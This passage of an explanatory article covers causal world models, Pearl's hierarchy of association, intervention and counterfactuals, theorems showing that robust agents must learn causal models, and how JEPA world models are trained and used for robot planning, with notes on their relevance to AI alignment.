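# Causal world models and counterfactual reasoning in AI alignment

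## Prediction, intervention and counterfactuals

A causal world model is a learned model of an environment that predicts what an action would change and how a past event would have turned out under a different action. The idea combines two lines of research. Engineers who build robots and game-playing agents work on *world models*, which learn to predict how an environment changes, usually given an action. Statisticians and computer scientists who study causation have worked out what a model must contain for its predictions about actions to be reliable. Both matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values, because a system that misjudges the effects of its actions can do damage while pursuing a harmless aim.

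*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents a world model as a probability distribution, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). Given the present state s and an action a, it assigns probabilities to the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, "world model" often means little more than this. Other researchers use the term for any general-purpose simulator, and some extend it to video generators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) begins by noting that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

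The formula is also ambiguous. "Given an action a" can mean that somebody saw a happen or that somebody made it happen, and the two meanings can lead to opposite predictions.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Three different questions can be asked about aspirin and headaches. The first is how often headaches clear within an hour among people who took aspirin. The second is how often they would clear within an hour if a doctor gave aspirin to everyone with a headache, including those who would not have chosen to take it. Giving everyone aspirin is an *intervention*, written do(X = x), which sets a variable from outside instead of just recording its value. The third is whether a particular woman who took aspirin at noon and felt well by one o'clock would have felt well by then without it. The answer is an *individual counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in one particular event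 under a different action, with all hidden factors unchanged.

In the following invented example, observing and intervening give opposite answers about whether aspirin helps. Suppose half of all headaches are severe. People with severe headaches take aspirin 80 per cent of the time, and people with mild ones 20 per cent. Aspirin raises everybody's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, from 20 to 40 per cent for severe headaches and from 70 to 90 per cent for mild ones. An observer who does not know how severe each headache was will find that 50 per cent of aspirin takers recover, against 60 per cent of the others. Aspirin therefore looks harmful to the observer, even though 65 per cent of people would recover if a doctor gave it to everybody and only 45 per cent would if the doctor withheld it from everybody.

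The observer's figures mislead because severity affects both who takes aspirin and who recovers. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when a hidden common cause creates or distorts an association between two variables. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and crime. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of birth rates in Europe, though changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. A model may predict very well when nobody intervenes but fail when somebody does, so predictive accuracy does not prove that a model is safe to act on.

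An observer who records severity can repair the error with the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is the severity. The formula takes the recovery rate at each severity and weights it by how common that severity is among all headaches, not just among aspirin takers: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, the doctor's figure. But it works only if severity is the sole common cause of taking aspirin and recovering. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, discusses the same three-variable arrangement in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) and notes that its assumptions have no testable implications, which means the data can neither refute nor support them. Researchers must either bring in the assumptions from outside the data or run a randomised trial, which assigns aspirin by coin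 toss so that severity doesn't affect who takes it.

Pearl arranges questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x), which covers what one observation implies about another. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which covers what happens when an action sets x. The highest is counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under action x, given that x′ and y′ occurred. Information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but in general not above. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, algorithms that try out actions and track the reward from each, at the level of intervention. A perfect trial might show that aspirin adds 20 recoveries per hundred people, but it can't show whether a particular woman who took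 aspirin would have recovered without it, because nobody can observe her in the same hour without the tablet.

### Structural causal models

The standard tool for all these questions is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of hidden background factors. In the notation of *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), each variable V_j obeys

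V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j)

where PA_j stands for its direct causes within the model (its "parents") and U_j for background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect produces a causal graph. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model.

Structural equations have a direction. A structural equation for mud describes how rain produces mud, so it cannot be rearranged into an equation for rain the way an ordinary algebraic equation could. This makes interventions easy to define. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the headache example, this removes the influence of severity on who took aspirin, which eliminates the confounding.

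Counterfactuals need additional notation, as Pearl and colleagues show with the example of a drive home. A driver takes a surface street instead of the freeway, meets heavy traffic and arrives after an hour. He thinks he should have taken the freeway. If one writes his estimate as the expected driving time given do(freeway) and a driving time of one hour, the same symbol stands for both the hour he drove and the unknown time he would have driven. A subscript separates the two. Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes when one replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps the background factors at u, their values on that evening. The hour he drove is still evidence about u. It suggests unusually heavy traffic, perhaps because of a brush fire, which may change the estimate for the freeway too.

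### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

A model with a single equation, Y = 2X + U, can illustrate Pearl's procedure. A drone is hovering near the edge of a no-fly zone. X is 1 if its controller fires a side thruster and 0 if not, Y is how many metres the drone drifts towards the zone, and U is the push of the wind, which averages zero over many flights. The wind is a *disturbance*, an unobserved factor that affects an outcome. On one flight, the thruster fires and the drone drifts 5 metres. The counterfactual question is how far it would have drifted on that flight if the thruster had not fired.

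1. *Abduction*: infer the hidden factors from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, the wind contributed U = 3.
2. *Action*: change the action and nothing else. Set X = 0.
3. *Prediction*: run the equation again with the inferred wind. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

Without the thruster, the drone would have drifted 3 metres. The interventional answer is an average drift of 0 over many flights with the thruster off, because the gusts cancel out. An engineer who had only that average might wrongly conclude that the drone would have stayed put on this windy flight. This matters when judging whether the thruster caused the drone to enter a no-fly zone. If the zone began 4 metres away, the drone entered only because the thruster fired. If it began 2.5 metres away, the drone would have entered anyway.

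The same steps carry over to models with several equations. Pearl and colleagues give the example of Joe, a student whose exam score Y depends on his hours in a remedial programme X and his homework H. Their equation is Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U, with all quantities measured in standard deviations from the average. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5, so his personal background term is U = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. If he had doubled his homework to H = 2, U would still be 0.75 and his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. This result is specific to Joe because U includes whatever talent or luck affected his score. Another student with the same hours and homework but a lower score would have a lower U, and therefore a lower result.

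The evidence often does not determine the hidden factors exactly. If the drone's sensor showed only that it drifted between 4 and 6 metres, the wind contributed between 2 and 4, so the counterfactual drift is also between 2 and 4. In general, abduction yields a probability distribution over the hidden factors, and the prediction averages over it. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a continuum from plain interventions, which condition on nothing about the particular case, to full counterfactuals, which condition on all the hidden factors. Many practical questions fall somewhere between. Researchers in reinforcement learning sometimes use "counterfactual" for an estimate of the reward that would follow an action from a given state. On this continuum, that estimate is closer to an intervention.

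The abduction step is hard for a world model. Many models draw random numbers as they simulate, so two simulated futures with different actions may also differ in their random draws. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a "same-world constraint" to prevent this. When engineers test another direction for a robot's grasp, the object's later motion should change, but its mass and friction should not. Two videos, one per action, can both be realistic and still violate this constraint. The equation in the drone example was also given, and even unlimited experimental data do not in general determine such equations.

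### What counterfactuals are for in alignment

Choosing between plans requires interventional predictions, because no plan has been carried out yet and the agent needs to know what each would cause. Hobbhahn and Seiler, in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, give the example of a drug whose use is correlated with milder disease. The drug may help, people who are less ill may take more of it, or a third factor may cause both. An agent that acts on the correlation is guessing which explanation is true. They add that a model with slightly wrong causal beliefs will make wrong predictions outside its training data, where a system that devises new plans is likely to operate. They do not claim that everything needs a causal model. A person who hears an alarm can sensibly become cautious without knowing the cause, though the best next step depends on whether it was a fire or an earthquake.

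Counterfactuals help distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. The textbook chapter *Counterfactual Reasoning* gives the example of a self-driving car that has an accident after braking for something on the road. One can ask whether turning left or sounding the horn would have prevented it. If nothing the car could have done would have helped, the accident was perhaps not its fault. Developers who correct a system after every bad outcome without checking this will partly be training it on factors outside its control. But to call a decision bad, one also needs to compare what could be expected from each option, given what was known beforehand. A driver stuck in traffic might have got home sooner by the freeway and still have chosen sensibly given what he knew when he set out.

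Counterfactuals also help determine whether an action harmed someone. Courts ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action, which compares the actual world with one where the defendant did not act. People seem to reason in a similar way outside court. In the Stanford HAI interview *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg describes shopping with a small child who puts things in the basket. The child's actions show an intention to help, but judging whether the child did help requires imagining the same trip without the child, which may well have been quicker. Gerstenberg also warns about using simulated counterfactuals as evidence, because a jury may find one vivid reconstruction of a car accident convincing when the lawyers could have produced a hundred others with different endings. An alignment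 method that relies on an AI system's account of what would have happened has the same problem, unless the system reports how uncertain the account is.

### How the idea developed

Both lines of research go back to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms use mental "working models" of the world to try out actions in advance. That same year, the economist Trygve Haavelmo simulated interventions by modifying equations in a model. Pearl describes his structural theory, set out in *Causality* (2000), as a descendant of the econometrics of the 1940s and 1950s. Craik's idea later appeared in computing. Control engineers have used models that predict the next state from the current state and an action since the 1950s, and around 1990 Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber each built learned models of this kind into agents.

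The term "world model" became widely used after Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained one neural network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and another to predict the next list from the current one and the action taken. A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters then chose the actions. On a car-racing game it scored 906 on average, enough to count as solving the game, against 632 without the predictive network. For a second game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's simulation and transferred it to the real game. They had collected the racing data by letting an agent act at random. Random actions share no hidden cause with what follows them, so the data did not have the kind of confounding that spoiled the aspirin figures. In the same year, Pearl argued that machine learning worked almost entirely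 at the level of association.

The two lines met in *causal representation learning*, the subject of the 2021 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues. Most work on causality had assumed that the variables, such as severity, aspirin and recovery, are given, but a camera provides only pixels. The paper describes discovering high-level causal variables from such raw data as a central problem. In its comparison of model types, structural causal models can answer both interventional and counterfactual questions, but the entry for whether they can be learned from data is a question mark.

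A year later LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, put a world model at the centre of a proposed design for intelligent agents. The model estimates missing information about the present state of the world and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. A separate module scores the predicted states, and the agent plans actions that it expects to lead to low scores. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say the main difference from older control engineering is that the system learns its model of the world. The world model's two functions resemble the abduction and prediction steps of counterfactual reasoning, but LeCun's agent uses them mainly to plan ahead, not to revisit particular past events. Whether building in explicit causal structure improves on a predictive model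 of equal capacity is still an open question in robotics. *WhatIf* (2026) proposes to settle it by experiment.

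## Whether capable agents must learn a causal model

Developers can build causal structure into an AI system, or they can train the system to perform well and let it learn whatever causal knowledge it needs. Many capable agents come from the second approach. Several theorems published since 2024 show that, under their assumptions, any agent that performs well across a wide enough range of conditions must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The main proofs show how an investigator who sees only the agent's choices could work out the model from them. These results count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

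People often credit this conclusion to Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, note that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state. A rule that prescribes the same action in every state is such a function.

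### Good decisions under changed conditions

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, set a harder test than good control by requiring the agent to decide well even after someone has changed the environment. Their task has a set of environment variables, one decision and a *utility*, a number that scores the outcome. In one example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller. The patient may have either of two diseases that nobody can observe directly, and the utility is the relief the drug brings minus its cost. Their theorem has four main premises.

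1. The decision affects the utility directly but changes nothing in the environment that the utility depends on. Labelling an image fits this description, while steering a robot does not.
2. The best decision depends on the environment. If prescribing were always right, the doctor would need to know nothing about diseases.
3. The agent copes with a very large set of *distribution shifts*, changes in how likely the variables are to take their various values. The shifts are interventions that alter a variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant to it or flipping it from yes to no. The set contains all such interventions on all the variables, and all random mixtures of them. The agent learns which shift has occurred but gets no chance to retrain.
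4. The agent's *regret* stays below a limit δ. Regret is the gap between the expected utility of the agent's decisions and that of the best possible ones. For every shift σ,

E[U | agent's policy under σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ

where a policy is a rule for choosing decisions from what the agent observes.

For almost all tasks, if δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility and all its probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects only how widely another varies and so leaves the expected utility unchanged. If δ is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph may miss weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is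 enough to find low-regret decisions, so under these premises learning to cope with the shifts is equivalent to learning the causal model.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition for why robust agents must learn a causal model. To control the utility while other people interfere with the environment, an agent must account for how the utility's direct causes affect it, then for what affects those causes, and so on upstream.

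### Reading a causal graph from an agent's choices

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan) illustrates the method with two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1. The agent guesses the value of A and scores 1 if the guess is right. The investigator knows this scoring rule but not whether B affects A.

The investigator first tells the agent that somebody has set B to 0. The agent guesses that A is 0, which shows only that 0 is the more likely value. To find out how much more likely, the investigator offers a lottery. With probability q somebody sets B to 0, and otherwise somebody sets A itself to 1. When q is 1, the best guess is still 0, and when q is 0, the best guess is 1. An optimal agent changes its guess at the value of q where both guesses are equally good, which in this example is 5/7.

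Let p be the probability that A is 0 when somebody sets B to 0. A guess of 0 wins with probability q × p. At the switching point it must win half the time, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0. Because 0.7 and 0.1 differ, B affects A. In the version by Richens and Everitt, both variables enter the utility, so the investigator can also test whether A affects B in the same way.

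An imperfect agent's switching point is less precise. If the agent may fall short of the best guess by up to 0.1, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the investigator's estimate of p can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78. That range is still far enough from the other probability, 0.1, to reveal the link. If the true probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.65, the same imprecision would have hidden it.

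Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents by computing the best decision and picking at random between the two available decisions whenever the worse one stayed within the regret limit. With a limit of 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the correct graph about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This confirms that the procedure can work with imperfect agents, but it is not evidence about trained neural networks, because the experiment did not include any.

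### Many goals in one environment

An agent whose environment never changes may still have to pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what such an agent must know. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and actions, that its transition probabilities stay constant over time, and that the agent fully observes the state. The model to recover is the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

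A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, it must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve half the time.

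The recovery algorithm gives the agent goals that it can meet in one of two ways. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 70 per cent of its pushes, and an investigator wants to recover this number from the robot's choices. The investigator asks the robot to push the door ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first action. It cannot influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. An optimal robot chooses "more than r" for every r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7 onwards, because 7 is the median number of openings. From a switch at 7, the investigator can infer that the true probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

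For agents with failure rate δ, the error in the recovered probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error limit is about 0.10 at a depth of 51 and 0.03 at a depth of 501. Depth matters more than reliability, because an agent that fails half the time at depth 501 still has a limit of 0.04. If the true probability of an event is one in a thousand, an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate at depth 501 could be wrong by 0.002, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and have no useful estimate of how often a rare accident happens.

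Short-sighted agents need not learn a causal model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its behaviour, even if it performs perfectly. If pushing is the most likely way to open the door, the robot should push whether that works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent. The exact figure matters only when the robot must compare courses of action over several steps.

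Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The algorithm still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many shifts. Suppose a robot records every hour whether a window is open and how warm the room is. The transition function gives the probability of each combination an hour later. The robot generally can't tell from this function whether opening the window cooled the room or the falling temperature led somebody to close the window within that hour. It can plan for any goal without knowing. But if somebody jams the window open, the robot needs to know which affects the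 other. Richens and colleagues suggest that different abilities may require different degrees of causal knowledge, in a hierarchy like Pearl's.

### When the agent's actions change the environment

The 2024 theorem does not cover most of what people mean by acting, because its first premise is that the agent's decision does not affect utility by changing the environment. According to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), this restricts the result to a very limited set of tasks. The theorem does not cover even a smart sprinkler whose controller gains utility when the lawn is wet and loses some for using water, because the controller's decision affects utility partly by wetting the lawn.

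*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that in mediated tasks, too, agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. The paper applies these results to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

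This result requires more assumptions. In the earlier workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume an agent that decides optimally under every shift. The investigator must know the utility function, the full list of variables, which variables the decision directly affects, and how those variables respond. The investigator therefore supplies the immediate effects of the agent's actions, and the procedure recovers only the rest of the model. This is a problem for safety, since the effects of an agent's actions are what an overseer most wants to learn. The procedure also scales poorly. With yes-or-no variables, its worst-case running time roughly quadruples with each variable added.

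### How demanding the premises are

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions under every mixture of interventions on every variable, including variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that decides well under fewer of these mixtures would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

Newer theorems require competence on fewer goals. The 2025 theorem covers all goals up to depth n, a number that grows doubly exponentially with n, though its proof uses only a small fraction of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for goals with at most two alternatives, and the number of such goals grows only exponentially. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a family of test goals that grows in proportion to the number of transitions.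 With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per goal, the family contains about 100,000 goals. Testing that many is feasible in a toy environment, but a household robot faces vastly more states.

Both papers also drop the assumption that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes has to require a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal without knowing anything about the environment.

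The complete failures in the 20-state experiment cast doubt on whether real agents meet the regret limit. Nayebi replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret, which is far more realistic. But the guarantee is weaker, because only part of the error bound shrinks as goals get longer. The rest is proportional to the average regret. For an agent with an average regret of 10 per cent, the bound never guarantees an average error below about 0.1, however long its goals are.

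The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent is told how its environment has changed. The LessWrong *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the agent as a mechanism that takes in an intervention and returns a policy. A doctor may get this kind of briefing when starting in a new ward, but a robot in an unfamiliar building usually has to work out what is different from its sensors. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unknown change is harder than coping with a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. That is correct, but fewer agents satisfy the premise if they must cope with unknown changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no label for their task or environment and see only their own history. Anything they know about their present environment must be in their memory, so the theorems have to be about memory.

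These doubts also affect the choice between building in causal knowledge and waiting for it to emerge. The theorems show that a robustly competent agent has learned a causal model, but not that ordinary training produces robust competence. For example, records of diseases and symptoms do not in general show which causes which, so no training method that relies on such records alone can guarantee that a classifier inferring disease from symptoms will make good decisions after every shift. According to slides by Causal Incentives (2024), the research group behind the 2024 result, generalisation is impossible where the data make it impossible to learn the causal model. In those cases, somebody must supply interventions or assumptions from outside.

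### What the recovered model leaves out

The 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence the utility, directly or through others. Suppose a delivery robot earns utility only for speed and tramples flowerbeds on its way. The damage does not affect its utility, so the theorem gives no reason to think the robot has learned anything about flowers. Many of the side effects that worry alignment researchers have this form. Nayebi similarly argues that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". Richens and Everitt hope that causal definitions of harm and deception will become practical because capable agents must already have the causal models these definitions require. That hope is justified only where the harm affects something the agent's training rewarded or penalised.

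The 2025 theorem does not cover environments with irreversible events, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and so repeat each test as often as necessary. Nayebi points out that when the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. He proves that the agent's memory must still separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions, but the hidden mechanism itself may stay undetermined.

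An agent may not use the model that an investigator recovers from it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would pass their test without doing any planning. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is much better evidence that a model is being used, but it comes from one network and one game.

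The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. The algorithm reconstructs the true environment, which works because a sufficiently competent agent must be roughly right about it. For a less competent agent, overseers would rather know its mistaken beliefs, such as which parts of its surroundings it considers safe to manipulate. Ceriscioli lists the study of such beliefs as future work. Richens and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model instead. This assumption is hard to check because a bad decision may come from either a wrong belief or poor planning.

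All these results concern interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. Nayebi proves that even an exact transition function does not in general determine individual counterfactuals unless the environment has no randomness. An investigator who recovered such a function from the drone described earlier might still be unable to tell whether the thruster caused the drone to enter the no-fly zone on a particular flight.

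## How joint-embedding predictive architectures work

An agent may acquire a world model as a by-product of learning to act, but engineers can also train one directly. In his 2022 design for intelligent agents, LeCun recommended doing this with a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its *representation* or embedding. It learns to predict the representation of a missing or future observation instead of its pixels.

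### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A JEPA trains on pairs of related observations, a context x and a target y. In a photograph, x might be the visible part and y a masked part. In a video, x might be the frames so far and y the next one. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, describe the training step as follows.

1. The *context encoder*, a neural network f, turns x into a representation f(x).
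2. The *target encoder*, f̄, turns y into a representation f̄(y).
3. The *predictor*, g, estimates the target's representation from the context's.
4. The *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, measures how far off the estimate is:

loss = ‖g(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖²

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains why this teaches the encoders something useful. If x shows the bonnet of a car and y its wheels, the predictor can succeed only if f(x) contains the information that this is a car. Training also discourages the target encoder from encoding random texture on the wheels, because that texture can't be predicted from the bonnet and including it in f̄(y) would raise the loss.

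LeCun prefers predicting representations to predicting pixels because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a pixel-predicting model has to predict the position of every blade of grass. A JEPA can leave the grass out of its representation and keep the path of a moving object. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report some experimental support for this approach in *LeWorldModel*. They trained a small JEPA for Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but only 86 per cent when they also trained it to reconstruct the pixels.

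But a planner may need to know about unpredictable events, such as a warning light coming on without notice. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) notes that JEPAs can instead favour distracting features that persist over time. Information can also go missing for less obvious reasons. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, Maes and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to read physical quantities from the representation. The probes recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, but their estimates of its rotation had a correlation of less than 0.25 with the true values. A planner that uses this representation has little basis for predicting the cube's final orientation.

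LeCun's design also gives the predictor an optional extra input, z, for unknown factors that could lead to different futures. The planning systems described below leave it out and predict a single future for each sequence of actions. If a gust of wind could push a drone left or right, a predictor trained on squared error will tend to predict the average of the two outcomes, even though that average may never happen.

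### Collapse and its remedies

The loss has a trivial solution. If both encoders output (0, 0) for every image, the predictor can output (0, 0) too, and the loss is zero. The representation then contains no information. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary along only a few of the available dimensions. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because training cannot change the pixels it has to match.

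A common remedy is to update the target encoder slowly. At each training step, the engineers treat the target's representation as a constant and adjust only the context encoder and the predictor, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. They then move the target encoder's weights θ̄ slightly towards the context encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

With m = 0.999, for example, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way at each step. V-JEPA 2 uses this method. The method works in practice, but the collapsed solution still has zero loss, and Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have a limited understanding of why training avoids it. Another option is to freeze a pretrained encoder. DINO-WM, an earlier world model, does this with an image encoder trained on about 124 million images. Freezing the encoder prevents collapse but also keeps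 it from adapting to the task.

LeJEPA instead adds a term to the loss that penalises collapse directly. The term, called SIGReg, pushes the representations in each batch of data towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg picks random directions, measures where each representation lies along each direction, and compares these positions with a standard bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution that matches in every direction matches as a whole. For positions h₁ to h_N along one direction, the penalty is

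T = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(i t hₙ)

and w(t) is a weighting function. SIGReg averages T over the directions. If every representation is at zero, φ(t) equals 1 for every t, while the bell curve's value is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. The gap makes the penalty large, so collapse no longer minimises the total loss. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 directions and multiplies the penalty by 0.1 before adding it to the prediction loss.

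Fu and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on Push-T with and without the SIGReg term. With it, a probe on the model's representation explained 95 per cent of the variation in the block's state. Without it, the probes explained none of the variation in the block, the agent or its actions.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that, for a given overall spread, it minimises certain errors of simple models built on the representation when the later tasks are unknown. (A later section discusses whether such a representation also recovers the real causes in the environment.) *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that SIGReg does not reach this target in practice. It also shows that the prediction loss works against the target by linking a representation's length to its direction, which are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.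 The paper's alternative, PolarReg, constrains length and direction separately. On the image collection ImageNet-1k, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. These results weaken the case for the Gaussian as the ideal target, but not the evidence that SIGReg prevents collapse.

### From prediction to planning

A JEPA trained only on video predicts what usually comes next, not what an action would change. For planning, the predictor must be *action-conditioned*, meaning that it receives the action as an input:

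ẑ_(t+1) = pred(ẑ_t, a_t)

where ẑ_t is the predicted representation at time t and a_t is the action. To set a goal, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner encodes it as z_g, runs candidate action sequences through the predictor, and keeps the sequence whose final representation is nearest to z_g.

In an invented example, each representation has only two numbers. A robot arm's camera image has the representation (0, 0), and the goal image has (3, 2). The predictor has learned that a push to the right adds (2, 0) and a push forward adds (0.5, 1.5). The planner compares three plans of two pushes each.

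| Plan | Predicted result | Squared distance to (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | (4, 0) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| right, forward | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| forward, forward | (1, 3) | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The planner selects "right, forward" but carries out only the push to the right. Suppose the gripper slips a little, and the new camera image has the representation (1.8, 0.3) instead of the predicted (2, 0). The planner starts again from (1.8, 0.3), so the error does not carry over into the next plan. Engineers call this method *model predictive control*.

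A robot's movements can vary continuously in direction and distance, so a planner cannot list every plan. LeWorldModel uses the *cross-entropy method*. It samples 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. On Push-T it repeats this up to 30 times, simulating as many as 9,000 sequences for one plan.

A world model can also be used to train a policy in advance, so that the agent doesn't need to search when it acts. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) did this for teams of agents in the video game StarCraft. On four of the eight combat tasks, its agents won at least as often as the best rival agents with a world model, and on seven they won more often than the best rivals without one.

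Confounding can mislead these planners because the training data contain actions that somebody chose for a reason. If a person steering a robot grips fragile cups gently, and the camera image doesn't show which cups are fragile, gentle grips may be correlated with broken cups in the recordings. The JEPA loss doesn't correct for this. Two variants, Causal-JEPA and Do-JEPA, try to bring training closer to interventions.

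### Results on robots and in simulators

Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict masked parts of more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included both failures and successes. Each action was a list of seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

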